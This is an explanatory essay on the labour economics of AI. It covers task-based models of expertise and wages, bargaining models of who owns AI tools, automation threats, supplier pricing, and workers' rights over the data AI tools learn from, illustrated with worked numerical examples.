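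They then compared the US government's task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Because the wording had changed almost everywhere, they used a language model to match descriptions with similar meanings. File clerks, for instance, had lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems. The study combines these changes with data on wages and employment in 303 US occupations in 1980 and 2018.

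Occupations with higher expertise scores pay more. Autor and Thompson measure expertise in standard deviations, a unit of how widely occupations differ. One standard deviation is about three-quarters of the gap between proofreaders and electricians. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the differences were about 14% in 1980 and 17% in 2018, so the scores capture something that years of education do not.

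Some individual scores look wrong. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers' tasks often have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency", which score low. Autor and Thompson point out that errors like these should matter less in comparisons of an occupation with its own past.

A more serious problem is that the data measure expertise by the average difficulty of an occupation's tasks, whereas in the model the hardest task determines who can enter. Suppose the claims tool estimated repair costs, the second-hardest task. If the tasks score from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3 to 2.75, which would be recorded as a loss of expertise. But nobody new could do the job, because handlers would still have to settle disputes. The model predicts higher pay in this case, even though the recorded loss of expertise would imply lower pay.

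### How much pay and employment changed

The measure is imperfect, but the results go in the predicted directions. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with wage growth about 18% higher than in other occupations. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with 5.1% lower employment. Losing hard tasks and gaining easy ones were each associated with lower relative pay.

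Separately from changes in difficulty, occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10% had about 3.3% higher wages and 14% higher employment. Autor and Thompson interpret a change in the number of tasks as a change in demand for the occupation, and a change in the tasks' difficulty as a change in the supply of people who can do it. This would explain why more tasks raise employment while harder tasks reduce it.

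The 18% figure is for a change of one standard deviation, and few jobs change by nearly that much. On average, the expertise of US jobs rose by less than 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Clerical work had the largest increase of the 12 broad groups, at about 0.03 standard deviations per decade. Over 38 years this adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to about 2% higher pay.

Average pay across all occupations rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so accounting clerks gained only about a tenth relative to the average. If their work changed as much as clerical work in general, the estimated effect of expertise explains about a fifth of that relative gain. Across all 303 occupations, changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the differences in wage growth. A better measure of expertise might account for more, but for now the study is more useful for predicting the direction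 of pay changes than their size.

These comparisons don't establish cause and effect, since employers might redesign a job because its pay is changing. Autor and Thompson therefore ran a second test using routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and are easy to program. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that had disappeared by 2018. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. Relative wages fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

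The prediction uses only the 1977 descriptions, so later changes in pay could not have influenced it. Other developments, such as foreign competition, could still have affected the same occupations. The result helps explain why employment in routine jobs fell for decades while wages in those jobs often did not. If routine tasks were the easy part of some jobs and the hard part of others, wages need not move the same way in all of them.

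The evidence on employment from this second test is weaker. The estimated effect is indistinguishable from zero unless Autor and Thompson exclude four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They exclude these occupations because the model assumes that some generic tasks always remain for people. But the four occupations show that machines can take over nearly all of a job, and a worker wondering about AI would want to know how likely that is.

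The changes in clerks' pay and employment have other possible explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they needed once each clerk could do more. For inventory clerks, the growth of online shopping probably increased demand for warehouse workers. Average pay also reflects both pay rises and changes in who does the job, such as less qualified accounting clerks leaving, and the study could not reliably separate the two.

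### Taxi drivers after satellite navigation

London cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, says that smartphone navigation has made this knowledge economically unnecessary. The remaining task is driving, which most adults can do. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that wages fell and many more people became drivers, as the model predicts when a job loses its hardest task.

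Thompson gives no figures, and the closest evidence is about the ride-hailing company Uber. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, compared US cities that Uber entered at different times and found that existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to those in cities without Uber. An earlier version of the study found that the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50% (Oxford Martin School, 2017). NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* found that the new drivers were more likely than traditional taxi drivers to be young or female, and to have a wage or salary job as well.

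These studies measure the effect of Uber, not of satellite navigation. Uber also matched drivers with passengers by phone, and in many cities it let people drive without a taxi licence. Where a city had limited the number of taxis, the lack of a licence requirement alone could have brought in many new drivers. The taxi case therefore shows that easier entry can reduce incumbents' pay, but not how much of the reduction came from satellite navigation.

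Satellite navigation had the opposite effect on air traffic controllers. Autor notes that without radar, GPS and two-way radios they could do little more than watch the sky. These tools created a job that takes years of training and paid a median of $132,250 in 2022.

### Could AI rebuild middle-class jobs?

Autor's 2024 paper is best known for a hopeful argument about AI. In the twentieth century, many people without degrees earned good wages in offices and factories by following rules accurately. Computers then took over much of this work. They also gave doctors, lawyers and managers easy access to information, which made their judgement more valuable. Many people who would once have worked in offices and factories ended up competing for low-paid service jobs.

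Autor thinks AI could reverse this because it can support judgement. With its help, people with some relevant training could take on work that doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors now do. This would create better jobs in the middle of the pay range and make expensive services cheaper. He cites an estimate that over four decades US healthcare prices rose by about 200% relative to household incomes, and education prices by about 600%.

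Autor's main precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic records helped by giving them better information, but he gives most of the credit to new training programmes, a certification system and changes to the law, which nurses won against opposition from the American Medical Association.

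He doesn't expect AI to let untrained people do such work, because tools of this kind help people who already know the basics. An amateur who follows a YouTube video to replace a fuse box will be in danger as soon as something looks different from the video, whereas an electrician could use the same video safely.

The precedent is less encouraging for workers without degrees, whom Autor particularly hopes to help. Nurse practitioners have more education than most Americans, and they gained legal authority that AI alone can't provide. Further down the pay scale, the job of inventory clerk opened to far more people, but its pay fell. Whether the newcomers were better off depends on what they would have earned elsewhere, which data on occupations can't show.

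In their paper on pro-worker AI, Autor and his co-authors raise the objection that letting more people do expert work lowers the pay of those who already do it. Autor answers partly that some of the incumbents' high pay comes from restricted competition. Autor and Thompson describe specialist diagnosis as close to a monopoly. If nurse practitioners can offer it with AI's help, doctors may earn less, but care will be easier for patients to get, especially in rural areas. They regard neither outcome as good or bad in itself, since that depends on where a person starts and what a society wants.

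Autor also thinks that demand for healthcare, education and software is almost limitless, so lower prices could create work for both newcomers and incumbents. This is not guaranteed. In the claims example, demand was elastic and the number of claims doubled, but the original handlers still took a 12% pay cut.

He also expects new kinds of expert work to appear. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But they accept that the people who gain from new work are usually not the people whose expertise has lost its value. Their proposals include giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, so that people would have income from machines as well as from work. This would help a dermatologist whose pay fell, but it probably would not replace all the income she lost.

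Workers other than the dermatologist may also lose. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) analyses a tool that helps middle-skilled workers with every task except the hardest. If firms can divide work freely, these workers take over more tasks from less skilled people than from experts, because the tool helps them most with simpler tasks. If jobs cannot be split up, the tool makes middle-skilled workers closer substitutes for experts, whose scarcity value falls.

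A paralegal with an AI tool might take routine work from a legal secretary or clients from a solicitor, and these shifts have different consequences for inequality. Autor's hope for the middle class depends mostly on the second kind of shift, which professional bodies also have the most reason to resist.

### Applying the model to current AI tools

Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", and applying it to AI calls for particular caution. Between 1977 and 2018, computers mostly took over tasks that programmers could describe as rules, which were usually among the easier parts of a job. AI learns from examples, so it can also do some things that experts can't put into words. If it takes over more of the hard tasks, more occupations could change in the way that inventory clerks' did than the historical average suggests.

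Averages for whole occupations can also hide opposite effects on people with the same job title. An AI coding tool takes over minor work for a senior programmer, such as looking up syntax, but for a junior it may take over the hardest thing she does, which is writing code that works. Autor and Thompson therefore expect seniors' pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall, although more people may enter the field. They also note that somebody has to train the next generation of seniors, and suggest arrangements like apprenticeships and medical residencies. The data on 303 occupations can't be used to test these predictions, because they give only one average for each occupation.

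The model also treats a task as either automated or not, but many AI tools do only part of a task or lower the skill it takes, which Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. In those cases, someone has to judge whether the tool has removed the hard part of the task.

Suppose an AI tool drafts contracts and a lawyer checks them. If finding a bad clause takes as much knowledge as writing a good one, the job is as hard to enter as before and the tool only saves time, so the model predicts higher pay as long as demand is elastic. If clients accept unchecked drafts, or if someone with less training can check them, more people can offer the service and lawyers' pay could fall. The same software could lead to either outcome, depending on how reliable clients think it is and who is liable when a contract goes wrong.

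## Bargaining models: who owns the tool

In the task models, competition sets a lawyer's pay. In bargaining models, she and her firm produce something together, either of them could walk away, and her pay depends on what each would then have left:

w = o + b × (V − F − o)

Here *w* is her pay, *V* is the value she and the firm produce together, *F* is the firm's fallback, *o* is her outside option and *b* is her bargaining share. The part in brackets is the surplus. She gets her outside option plus her share of the surplus, and the firm gets the rest.

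Suppose *b* is 0.5. Before the tool, V = 100, F = 20 and o = 50, so the surplus is 30 and her pay is 65. A tool then raises V to 140:

| | V | F | o | Surplus | Her pay | The firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| The tool only raises output | 140 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 55 |
| The employer's tool also makes her easy to replace | 140 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 55 | 85 |
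| She owns the tool and can take it elsewhere | 140 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

The worker becomes 40% more productive in each case, but her pay can be anywhere between 55 and 100. A trial that measured only her output would not show this difference in pay.

She can also lose pay without any risk of losing her job. With V at 140, her pay falls below 65 once the firm's fallback passes 60, but the firm has no reason to let her go until its fallback passes 90, when there is no surplus left to share. While the fallback is between 60 and 90, she keeps her job at lower pay, and the loss would not appear in employment figures.

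A bargaining share of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is probably too high. It gives her a 31% rise when only V changes, whereas the research that Card reviewed implies a rise of 2 to 6% for a productivity gain of that size, which would put *b* between about 0.03 and 0.08. At 0.05, she earns 51.5 before the tool, 53.5 if it only raises output, 50.5 if it also makes her replaceable and 82 if she can take it elsewhere. Someone with a small share already earns little more than her outside option, so becoming easier to replace lowers her pay only slightly, while a better outside offer raises it a lot.

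### When every firm has the tool

In the examples so far, only one firm or one lawyer has had the tool. Once everyone has it, the lawyer is also worth 40% more to other firms, and a replacement is worth 40% more to her own firm. If V, F and o all rise by 40%, to 140, 28 and 70, her pay also rises by 40%, to 91.

But firms are now competing to sell more legal work, so the price falls, which lowers V, F and o. Her pay is 73 if the price falls by 20%, 65 if it falls by 29% and 55 if it falls by 40%. The earlier demand formula gives a fall of 29% when the elasticity is 1 and the number of lawyers is fixed. At that price, she and the firm both earn what they did at the start, and clients get the whole gain. A different bargaining share would not change this, because it divides the money between her and the firm without affecting how much clients pay.

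A tool that makes lawyers easy to replace lowers a lawyer's pay more when every firm has it, because other firms would also offer her less. Suppose that moving to another firm still leaves her 15 worse off, as it did before the tool. If F is 80 at every firm, her pay falls to 45, compared with 55 if only her own firm has the tool, even before the price of legal work changes.

Her outside option also depends on whether there are other employers. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give an example in which programmers could get 0.25 outside the industry but earn 1.49 because they are scarce. When they team up with writers, their pay rises to 4.13 although they are no better at programming. Firms can copy an AI system's expertise for the cost of the computing power, so it never becomes scarce in this way. If firms run by AI drive out the firms that employ people, pay can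 fall to what people would get outside the industry.

### Control of the tool and investment in skill

A contract can say who may use a tool and how to share the income from it, but it can't cover every future use, so someone needs the right to decide whatever it leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as this right. When one side buys it, the other side loses it, which changes how willing each side is to invest.

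Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow the definition of ownership to the power to stop other people from using the asset. In their example, the chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that one very rich customer values at 240. The skill is useless on any other boat, and the yacht's skipper is easy to replace.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives the chef 80, which is less than the cost of learning the cuisine, so he doesn't learn it. If the chef or the customer owns the yacht, the two of them can do without this skipper. The chef then gets 120, which makes the training worthwhile.

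The lawyer faces a similar decision. Suppose the tool raises V to 140 only if she learns to use it well, and the effort of learning is as bad for her as losing 25 in pay. If the firm owns the tool, her pay rises by only 20, so she doesn't learn, even though learning would have raised V by 40. If she owns it and can take it elsewhere, her pay rises by 35 and she learns. If learning to use the firm's tool would make her easier to replace, perhaps because the tool learns from her corrections, she has a reason to avoid using it.

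Her ownership also weakens the firm's incentive to invest. Suppose the firm has to spend 15 to connect the tool to its files. It would gain 20 if it owned the tool but only 5 if she did. In Grossman and Hart's theory, control should therefore go to whichever side's investment matters more. Hart and Moore add that a person without whom the asset is useless should own it, even if that person has nothing to invest. By this argument, a dermatologist should own a diagnostic tool that only a dermatologist can use, but the argument fails if a nurse can use it too.

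These are claims about efficiency, and they assume that whoever should own an asset can afford to buy it. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. In practice, firms own nearly all the productive assets they use, and employees rarely own any. The lawyer who earns 100 because she owns her tool is therefore more likely to be self-employed than an employee.

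Even a lawyer who pays for her own AI subscription does not own the tool in Hart and Moore's sense, because the supplier can still stop her from using it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that act through a user's account. The user holds the account, but the platform controls how an agent may act on it and so can determine how much the user's right is worth.

When anyone can subscribe to the same chatbot, neither a lawyer nor her firm can keep it from the other. Ownership then matters more for the things that make the chatbot useful in a particular job, such as client files and a library of past contracts, which the firm usually controls.

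### The threat to automate

The firm's fallback can improve before anyone has used a new tool. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, built this idea into a model of the whole US labour market. It works as follows:

1. A firm with an unfilled job finds out what it would cost to automate that job. The cost varies at random from one period to the next.
2. If the cost is low enough, the firm buys a robot. Otherwise it advertises the job.
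3. If it finds a candidate, the two bargain over pay. The firm could leave the job open and perhaps automate it later, so an empty job is worth something to it.
4. The better the prospects for automation, the more an empty job is worth and the less the candidate can ask for.

Leduc and Liu call this a loss of bargaining power, although in the formula F rises and the worker's share *b* stays the same. The distinction matters because lowering *b* alone did not reproduce their results. The threat does not necessarily reduce employment, because firms have more reason to create jobs when an empty job is worth more, and these new jobs can offset those lost to robots.

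The model's main success is explaining why US wages rise so little when employers are short of workers. Between 1985 and 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages. The 2020 model reproduces this figure, but the figure falls to about 9 if firms in the model cannot automate. The effect is smaller in the February 2023 draft of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, where removing the option to automate reduces the relative fluctuation by 36%. In the final version, published in 2024, Leduc and Liu still describe the mechanism as quantitatively important.

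Fitting past data in this way shows that the threat could be holding wages down, but other explanations might fit equally well. It is even weaker evidence about the long run. The two economists concluded in a 2019 San Francisco Fed letter, *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, that automation had contributed substantially to the fall in the US labour share over two decades. But their 2020 paper says that the model concerns movements over the business cycle, not long-run trends.

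More direct evidence comes from comparing workers. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined US survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. Workers in more automatable occupations earned less, and experience added less to their pay. Arnoud attributes this to the threat of automation alone, but the index cannot separate that threat from other things automatable jobs share, such as exposure to foreign competition. The draft by Leduc and Liu also compares 15 US industries. When computers became cheaper, industries with more potential for automation had larger increases in vacancies and larger falls in unemployment. This supports what the model predicts about job creation but doesn't test whether the threat lowers pay.

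Studies disagree about whether unions protect workers from the threat of automation. Arnoud found a larger effect on wages where unions were stronger. In German manufacturing, Byambasuren found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in the east, where unions are weaker. Both could be right under the formula. A rise of 60 in the firm's fallback costs a worker 30 if her share is 0.5 but only 12 if it is 0.2, so workers with strong unions, who get a larger share, have more to lose. But a strong union may also stop the firm from replacing people, which would keep the fallback from rising.

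The OECD paper *Automation and occupational wage trends* estimates that if US union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, earnings in highly routine occupations might have grown as fast as those in low-paid occupations between 1984 and 2015, instead of falling behind. It also warns that protecting pay this way may increasingly lead to job losses.

All of this evidence concerns robots and computers, and mostly routine work. When Leduc and Liu extended their model to two skill levels, they assumed that automation replaces low-skilled workers and complements high-skilled ones, and the pay gap between the two groups widened. This mechanism hurts a professional only if AI can do her work, or lets someone cheaper do it, well enough to make the employer's threat to replace her believable.

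### The tool's supplier

The company that sells the tool also wants a share. Suppose the buyer has to commit to an annual licence before anyone negotiates pay, and a supplier with no competitors charges the most that the buyer will accept. The numbers are those of the lawyer with a bargaining share of 0.5:

| | Highest fee | Her pay after any fee | The firm keeps after any fee |
|---|---|---|---|
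| The firm buys a tool that only raises output | 20 | 85 | 35 |
| The firm buys a tool that also makes her easy to replace | 50 | 55 | 35 |
| She buys a tool that she can take elsewhere | 35 | 65 | 40 |

Each tool adds 40 to output, but the supplier can charge 50 for the one that makes the worker easy to replace. The extra 10 comes out of her pay. She and the firm together keep 90, less than the 100 they had before the tool existed. A supplier with market power can therefore profit from weakening a worker's bargaining position, even if doing so adds no output.

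The timing of the fee affects who bears it and how much the supplier can charge. If the firm pays only while the worker is using the tool, she and the firm share the fee, and the supplier can charge up to 40 for the tool that only raises output. Competition between suppliers would push all of these fees down towards the cost of supplying the tools.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms that adopt it stop employing less skilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy and push down wages there. The supplier charges a usage fee, which raises firms' cost per unit, and an access fee, which reduces the number of firms that can stay in business.

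The displaced workers' wages limit what the supplier can charge. Suppose AI replaces less skilled labour that costs a firm 50 per unit. With no access fee, the firm would pay up to 50 for the AI. Once its rivals adopt AI too, those workers' wages fall. If the same labour now costs 40, the firm will go back to hiring people if the supplier charges more than 40. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges as much as this limit allows. If a regulator caps only the usage fee or only the access fee, the supplier raises the other one.

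In this model, displaced workers can lose twice, first when cheap AI arrives and again when its price goes up. A slightly higher price doesn't bring their jobs back, because AI is still cheaper than people, but it raises the prices of what these workers buy. Skilled workers who kept their jobs usually lose from a higher AI price too, because firms produce less and need fewer of them. The model assumes that all the AI supplier's profits leave the country and that no rival, such as a freely available AI model, holds down its prices, and both assumptions make the losses larger.

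Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a partly different conclusion about prices. They calculate that an AI company that cared about general welfare as well as profit should charge close to cost, while one that cared mainly about stable employment should, in the short run, charge more than the profit-maximising price. A high enough price can protect jobs by keeping firms from using AI. The monopolist in Athey and Scott Morton's model avoids charging that much because it would lose its customers.

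According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the supplier's profits may be too small early on for a tax on them to compensate the first workers who lose out, although they could be enough later.

The other remedy is more competition between the companies that build products on an AI model. A law firm could then have dozens of drafting tools to choose from, all running on the same few models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that price competition between such companies can raise or lower the model provider's profits, while competition over quality always raises them.

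It is unclear how much market power suppliers have in practice. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. It did find that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, but this is only a correlation.

### The Reverse Big Push

A firm that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, but other firms lose some of the sales those wages funded. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that each bear only a fraction of the spending lost through their own layoffs. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, whatever the others do. Falling wages don't solve this, because they change how much spending is lost but not the fraction each firm bears.

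*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a different trap, in which a firm automates only because the others do. The title refers to an older theory that factories can become profitable together because the wages each pays create customers for the rest.

In their model, every firm in a region already uses AI. It can keep a full team working alongside the AI, which is augmentation, or replace part of the team, which is automation. A team is a fixed cost, while AI fees rise with sales. A team also improves the service, so the firm can charge more and pass on a smaller share of each sale to the AI supplier. Keeping the team is worthwhile if:

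difference in the AI supplier's share of sales × sales > payroll saved by automating

Suppose a full team costs 100 and automation would save 60 of that. AI fees take 10% of sales with a full team and 30% without one. Workers spend half their wages on local services, the firms' owners live elsewhere, and clients outside the region spend 265 at each firm.

| | Sales per firm | Profit from keeping the team | Profit from automating |
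|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | 315 | 183.5 | 180.5 |
| All other firms automate | 285 | 156.5 | 159.5 |

Each firm does best by copying the others. Each earns 183.5 if they all keep their teams and 159.5 if they all automate, but once they have all automated, no firm can earn more by rebuilding its team alone.

Banerjee and Wang propose that firms that automate should pay those that keep their teams. They compare this to carmakers that sell too few electric cars buying credits from those that sell more. The payments would stop once every firm had a team again. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax or subsidy would have to be permanent, because firms would always want to automate.

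The trap depends on one firm's wages making a real difference to another firm's sales, and on AI fees being a large cost. If wages are fixed and owners live elsewhere, it exists only within a range of payroll savings whose upper limit is 1 + κμ times its lower limit. Here κ is the difference in the AI supplier's share of sales (0.2 in the example) and μ is the share of income that people spend on local services (0.5). The upper limit is therefore only 10% above the lower one, and the trap exists if automation would save between about 57% and 63% of payroll. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates, regardless of what the others do.

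For many professional firms, the range would probably be narrower still. If AI fees took 1% of a law firm's sales with a full team and 4% without one, and people spent 30% of their income on local services, the limits would be less than 1% apart. The payroll saved would also have to be about 3% of sales, to match the extra fees. If AI could save more than that, firms would automate because it was cheaper, and there would be no trap.

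If laid-off workers quickly replaced half their lost earnings, the gap between the limits in the example would shrink from 10% to 5%. Flexible wages also narrow the gap. Local ownership can widen it, to about 18% if residents own all the firms, because automated firms still send more money out of the region in AI fees.

Banerjee and Wang do not estimate any of these quantities for a real region, but they have some support for their assumption that clients value human involvement. They cite a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on advice, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked with the AI. For a professional negotiating her own pay, the value clients place on human involvement matters more than the trap, because it limits how well the firm could manage without her.

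## Who owns the knowledge the tool learns from

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from customer support to explain how a worker's judgement ends up in a tool. An AI assistant drafts a reply to a customer who can't pay a bill, and a support agent replaces it with one that applies an approved hardship exception. The company stores both replies, and a quality team turns the agent's version into an approved example that the assistant can look up. Engineers then use both replies to train the assistant's successor. If the agent resigns, she takes her experience with her, but the company can still handle such customers her way.

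The effect is larger when a firm trains a tool on its best performers' records and colleagues start using their methods, as happened at one call centre. The firm can then replace an expert more easily, because her successor starts with much of what she knew, and this can lower the expert's pay. The best performers are the most exposed, since they can learn little from a tool built from their own methods.

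Employers usually control the records the tool learns from. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, note that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data their work generates, and that the employer owns the copyright in what they produce on the job. Even with such rights, a worker might have little to take away. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that a firm could give her a copy of the prompts and templates she wrote, with client details removed. But once engineers have used her corrections to train a model, there is no separate item to return, and current methods can't reliably remove one person's contribution from the model.

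### When know-how becomes company property

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice, while codified knowledge is written down and taught. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI codifies much knowledge that used to be tacit, so that a firm can store, copy and own it. Their model builds on the property-rights theory of Hart and Moore.

In the model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. A café is useless to anyone who does not know local tastes, and the managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters. Each party's share of the income is the amount they would add to it by joining the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join one at a time.

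As an invented example of what this means for pay, suppose each café makes 100 a year if its manager and headquarters work together, or 50 if the manager owns it and runs it alone. After AI has codified the managers' knowledge, headquarters can run and coordinate both cafés without them and make 200 in total. Each manager who stays adds 20 to that.

| | Total income | Each manager gets | Headquarters gets |
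|---|---|---|---|
| Managers own the cafés, knowledge is tacit | 200 | 75 | 50 |
| Headquarters owns the cafés, knowledge is tacit | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Headquarters owns the cafés and the codified knowledge | 240 | 10 | 220 |

Managers who own their cafés could ask to be bought out. Headquarters gains 170 by taking over everything and the managers together lose 130, so some price would leave all three better off. An employed manager, whose employer already owns both the café and the recordings, has nothing to sell, and her pay falls from 50 to 10.

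Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are mainly interested in which arrangement is more efficient. While the knowledge is tacit, managers should own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn and doesn't weaken headquarters' own reasons to invest. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is certainly better if:

gain from coordination > 1 + 3 × local autonomy

The gain from coordination is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the return on a manager's learning. Local autonomy is the fraction of that return she could get without headquarters. If she could get half, the gain from coordination has to be more than 2.5.

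AI also helps headquarters process more information. With 100 cafés and the same local autonomy, the gain from coordination would have to exceed about 3 if headquarters could track half of the cafés, but only about 1.5 if it could track all of them.

Whether an owner or an employee has more reason to learn depends on the gain from coordination. Suppose a manager could learn something that would add 12 to her café's income, or 6 if she ran it alone. With no gain from coordination, she would get 9 of the 12 as an owner and 6 as an employee. Coordination raises the employee's reward, and above the 1 + 3α threshold, where α is local autonomy, she has more reason to learn than an owner would. Below the threshold she has less reason to learn, but central ownership can still be more efficient if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

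But this assumes that what she learns is useful only while she is there. If AI also captures each new lesson, headquarters can use it without her, and she gets nothing for having learned it under the same rule for dividing income. That may matter more than who runs the office to a professional deciding whether to spend her evenings mastering a new field.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields as an early example. In the 1980s, its headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give out free samples. The example shows that a firm can use codified knowledge to take decisions away from local managers, but not what happened to those managers' pay.

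Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move the other way, out of headquarters. In many chains, headquarters holds the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply, while local staff follow a manual. A restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects access to spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

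Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the logic can reverse if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, but they think coordination will usually favour the centre. Neither side tests its prediction on generative AI and pay. The effect on a skilled employee's bargaining power probably depends on what the tool learned from. Many workers now use both general chatbots, which anyone can buy, and tools trained on their firm's own records. A general chatbot makes it easier for the employee to set up on her own, so it improves her outside option. A tool trained on the firm's records stays with the firm if she leaves, so it improves the firm's fallback.

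### What workers do when they find out

Workers may respond by sharing less. Cullen and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with 1,039 full-time US workers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys. More than 80% said their employer's documents and training materials left out some of what they knew about dealing with clients.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch one of two videos, each about two minutes long. Both videos described what AI can do at work, such as handling customer calls and preparing slides, but only one explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of employees. The researchers then asked participants how willing they were to share their own knowledge with their employer.

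| Share of workers unwilling to | Saw the control video | Saw the video about recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Record a demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Share relevant messages from personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Share relevant prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

A combined index of these answers rose by about a third. Among the individual answers, only the change in documentation was statistically significant at the 5% level. The video had no detectable effect on whether people said they would work more slowly or less well under monitoring. Even among those who watched it, no more than a quarter were unwilling to share each kind of knowledge.

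These are statements of intention, and someone who refused a real employer could lose her job. The researchers therefore also asked participants for permission to train an AI survey-taker on their answers, which was a choice about work they were actually doing. About 95% of the control group agreed, compared with 92% of those who had seen the video about recordings, an only marginally significant difference.

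The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey designed to train such a system. The control group asked for $49 on average and the other group for $63, but the difference could be due to chance. Among participants who also read a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high, the averages were $37 and $42. Knowing what their data is for doesn't help people much in a negotiation if someone else can supply the same data.

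The March 2026 version of the study, which had 971 participants, found a larger effect, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Its video explained that AI could learn from participants' own survey answers. Of those who saw it, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for their past survey data, compared with 25% of the control group. Giving up $10 is stronger evidence than stating an intention, but the choice still concerned survey answers, which are worth far less to most people than the expertise behind their main job.

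### Why selling your own records can backfire

Cullen and colleagues also asked participants who had seen the video about recordings which rules they would like. The most popular was individual ownership, under which each worker decides whether to sell her data to her employer. Its support is 64% in the draft's chart but about 70% in the text. Joint ownership, under which workers in the same role decide together, had 46% support. In their economic model, joint ownership would often pay workers more than individual ownership.

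Two hypothetical lawyers, Ana and Ben, illustrate the problem. They know exactly the same things, and each produces 100 a year. Each has a bargaining share of 0.5 and, as the model assumes, no outside option, so each earns 50. During the first year, the firm records how they work. By the second, it has trained a tool that can produce 80 in either job, perhaps with an unskilled assistant operating it.

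If the firm owns the records, it can get 80 from Ana's job without her. Only the other 20 is left to bargain over, and her pay falls to 10. She would lose 40 by letting the tool learn from her, so she has a reason to keep her methods to herself. But hiding them helps only if Ben does the same, because the tool can learn everything from him. If hiding is free and everyone hides everything, output disappears in the first year and the firm has no useful tool in the second. The firm and the workers are then all worse off than if AI did not exist. In practice, it is hard to do a job without showing how, so the loss would be smaller.

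Each lawyer could instead own their own records. If Ana and the firm then fail to agree, she leaves and the firm has to delete her records. But it still has Ben's, which contain the same knowledge, so the tool still produces 80 in her job and she gets 10 again. The firm's position against Ben is equally strong because it has Ana's records.

| Pay of each lawyer in the second year | The tool can produce 80 per job | The tool can produce 120 per job |
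|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50 | 50 |
| The firm owns the records | 10 | 0 |
| Each lawyer owns her or his own records | 10 | 0 |
| The lawyers own the records jointly | 50 | 60 |

Under joint ownership, the firm loses both lawyers and both sets of records if negotiations fail. It can't use Ben's knowledge against Ana, so the two bargain over everything the firm produces. When the tool is better than they are, total output rises from 200 to 240 and they get half the increase. They also have no reason to hide what they know, as long as sharing more never lowers their own pay.

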